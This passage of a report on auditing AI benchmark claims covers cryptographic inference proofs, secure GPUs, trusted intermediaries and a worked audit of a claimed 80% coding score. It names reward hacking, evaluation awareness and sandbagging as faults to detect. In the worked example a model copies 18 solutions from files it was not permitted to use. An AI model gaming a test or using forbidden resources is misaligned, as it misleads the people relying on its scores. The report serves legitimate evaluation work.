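Sable proves the whole reply, including the sampling and where it stops. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the reply and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving one run of GPQA Diamond would cost about $13 if each question and its reply fitted into 4,096 tokens. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run, and Solberg proved sequences of at most 16,384. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each would build up a history of 200,000 tokens, about 12 times as long as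 the longest sequence Solberg proved.

Sable also has to replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary GPU calculations can vary slightly from run to run. In a test on one model, the whole-number version and the original agreed on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. Benchmark scores changed less. On two other models, they stayed within 1.7 points of the original on MMLU and GSM8K, a small difference that would still matter in a close ranking. The proofs also leak information about the model's weights, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model, so Sable is better suited to open models.

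*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) generates proofs for replies from a model as companies normally run it, without changing the arithmetic. The proofs still take a lot of computation. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has so far tried only parts of the method on larger models.

A faster approach is to check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the developer commit to a record of the whole calculation and then reveal the values along one path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while an older system took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B in full. Checking a single path can miss an error elsewhere, and the developer has to reveal some of the weights.

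| Method | Tested by | Largest model tried | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| statistical identity check | *API-TAIL* | 31 billion parameters | under $0.16 in fees per audit |
| secure ordinary processor | Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion | 48 times the GPU cost per token |
| secure GPUs | Asad and Grunseid | 397 billion | 1–3% slower with a 229-billion-parameter model |
| proof that hides the weights | Anthropic | 400 billion | 70–95 times normal computing |
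| proof of a whole reply | Solberg | 32 billion | 41–50 times normal computing time |

Of these methods, only secure GPUs both link the results strongly to the tested model and are practical for a full benchmark. Cryptographic proofs could still be useful for spot checks, such as proving that the model produced a few replies chosen at random after the test.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

Auditors who use a developer's API have to trust the developer not to keep their questions. Some developers promise not to store data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that auditors can verify this. Auditors also have little bargaining power, because developers grant access voluntarily and can refuse it if they dislike the auditors' terms.

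Secure hardware could protect both the developer and the evaluator, but trials have been small. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a test that the non-profit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure H100 GPUs and small models that were not in commercial use. In another early demonstration, the evaluator could not see the model's weights but did learn its architecture.

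A trusted intermediary would receive the model from the developer and the questions from the auditor, run the test, and give each side only what it was entitled to know. This would require no new technology. The outside bodies that would run launch benchmarks could also serve as intermediaries. Bucknall and colleagues expect companies to resist giving up that much control.

Complete secrecy also deprives the auditor of the developer's help. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Auditors could keep the questions secret but discuss the harness and known problems with the developer before the test.

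### Which remedy helps with which fault

No single proposal deals with all the ways in which a score can mislead. "Mostly" in this table assumes that the people involved carry out the remedy well:

| Cause of a misleading score | Outside standard runs | AAL-2 audit | Better test management | Secure hardware or proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| different harness, prompt or budget | mostly | partly | no | partly |
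| company publishes only its best runs | partly | mostly | no | partly |
| tested model differs from released one | partly | mostly | no | mostly |
| contamination | no | partly | mostly | no |
| faulty questions or scorer | no | partly | mostly | no |
| saturation | no | no | mostly | no |
| reward hacking | partly | partly | partly | no |
| evaluation awareness or sandbagging | no | partly | partly | no |

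Secure hardware shows which model and code produced a score, but the score can still come from memorised answers. The hardware also doesn't stop a company from running a test many times elsewhere and attesting only the best version. Fresh, well-checked questions solve different problems and are useful even without cryptography. The table lists no strong remedy for reward hacking or evaluation awareness, because people still have to read transcripts and judge what the model was doing.

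### Checking a claimed 80%

Suppose a company claims that its new model solves 400 of the 500 tasks (80%) in a coding benchmark for agents, with one attempt at each. An auditor would first need to know exactly which model version, tasks, harness, budget and scoring rule the claim refers to. The auditor would also ask for a record of every run, because if the company had run the test ten times and published the best result, the score would be too high even if every setting was correct.

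The next step is to confirm that the submitted model is the one customers will get, by comparing hashes in secure hardware or by repeating some tasks after release. The auditor then reruns the benchmark in the company's harness. Suppose repeated runs show that the model always solves 350 tasks, never solves 50, and solves the other 100 half the time. Only those 100 tasks vary, so the standard error of one run is

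√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 500 = 0.01

The standard error of a single run is 1 percentage point, so two single runs should differ by no more than about 2.8 points, and a rerun between 77% and 83% would support a reported score of 80%. The usual formula for independent samples would allow a gap of 5 points, which is too lenient when both runs use the same tasks. Reporting the best of ten runs would raise the score by about 1.5 points on average.

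Suppose the model also solves 400 tasks in the rerun. The score is now reproducible, but the auditor still has to examine the tasks and transcripts. Engineers find 20 tasks whose tests reject correct work, all of which the model failed, and 30 whose tests accept incomplete work, all of which it passed. Without these 50 tasks, the model has solved 370 of 450, or 82.2%. The transcripts then show that it copied 18 of those solutions from files it was not supposed to use. The auditor should publish the score both with these 18 counted as failures (352 of 450, or 78.2%) and with them left out (352 of 432, or 81.5%).

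To test for contamination, the auditor has the model attempt 100 new tasks, and it solves 66. That is 12 points below its 78.2% on the old tasks, and chance could explain a gap of about 10. The model may have memorised some of the old solutions, or the new tasks may be harder. Running other models that are unlikely to have seen the old tasks would help distinguish these explanations. If their scores also drop by about 12 points, the new tasks are probably harder.

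If the company also claims to lead its rivals, the auditor has to run all the models in a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. Suppose the new model scores 72% in the shared harness and a rival scores 75%. The company's 80% would still fairly describe what the model can do with the company's own tools, but it would not support the claim that the model is better than the rival.

Once the model is public, an independent tester could do much of this without the company's help, including the shared-harness comparison, the new tasks and, if the existing tasks are public, the review of them. The company would still have to supply its harness, the record of its earlier runs and proof of which model it tested.
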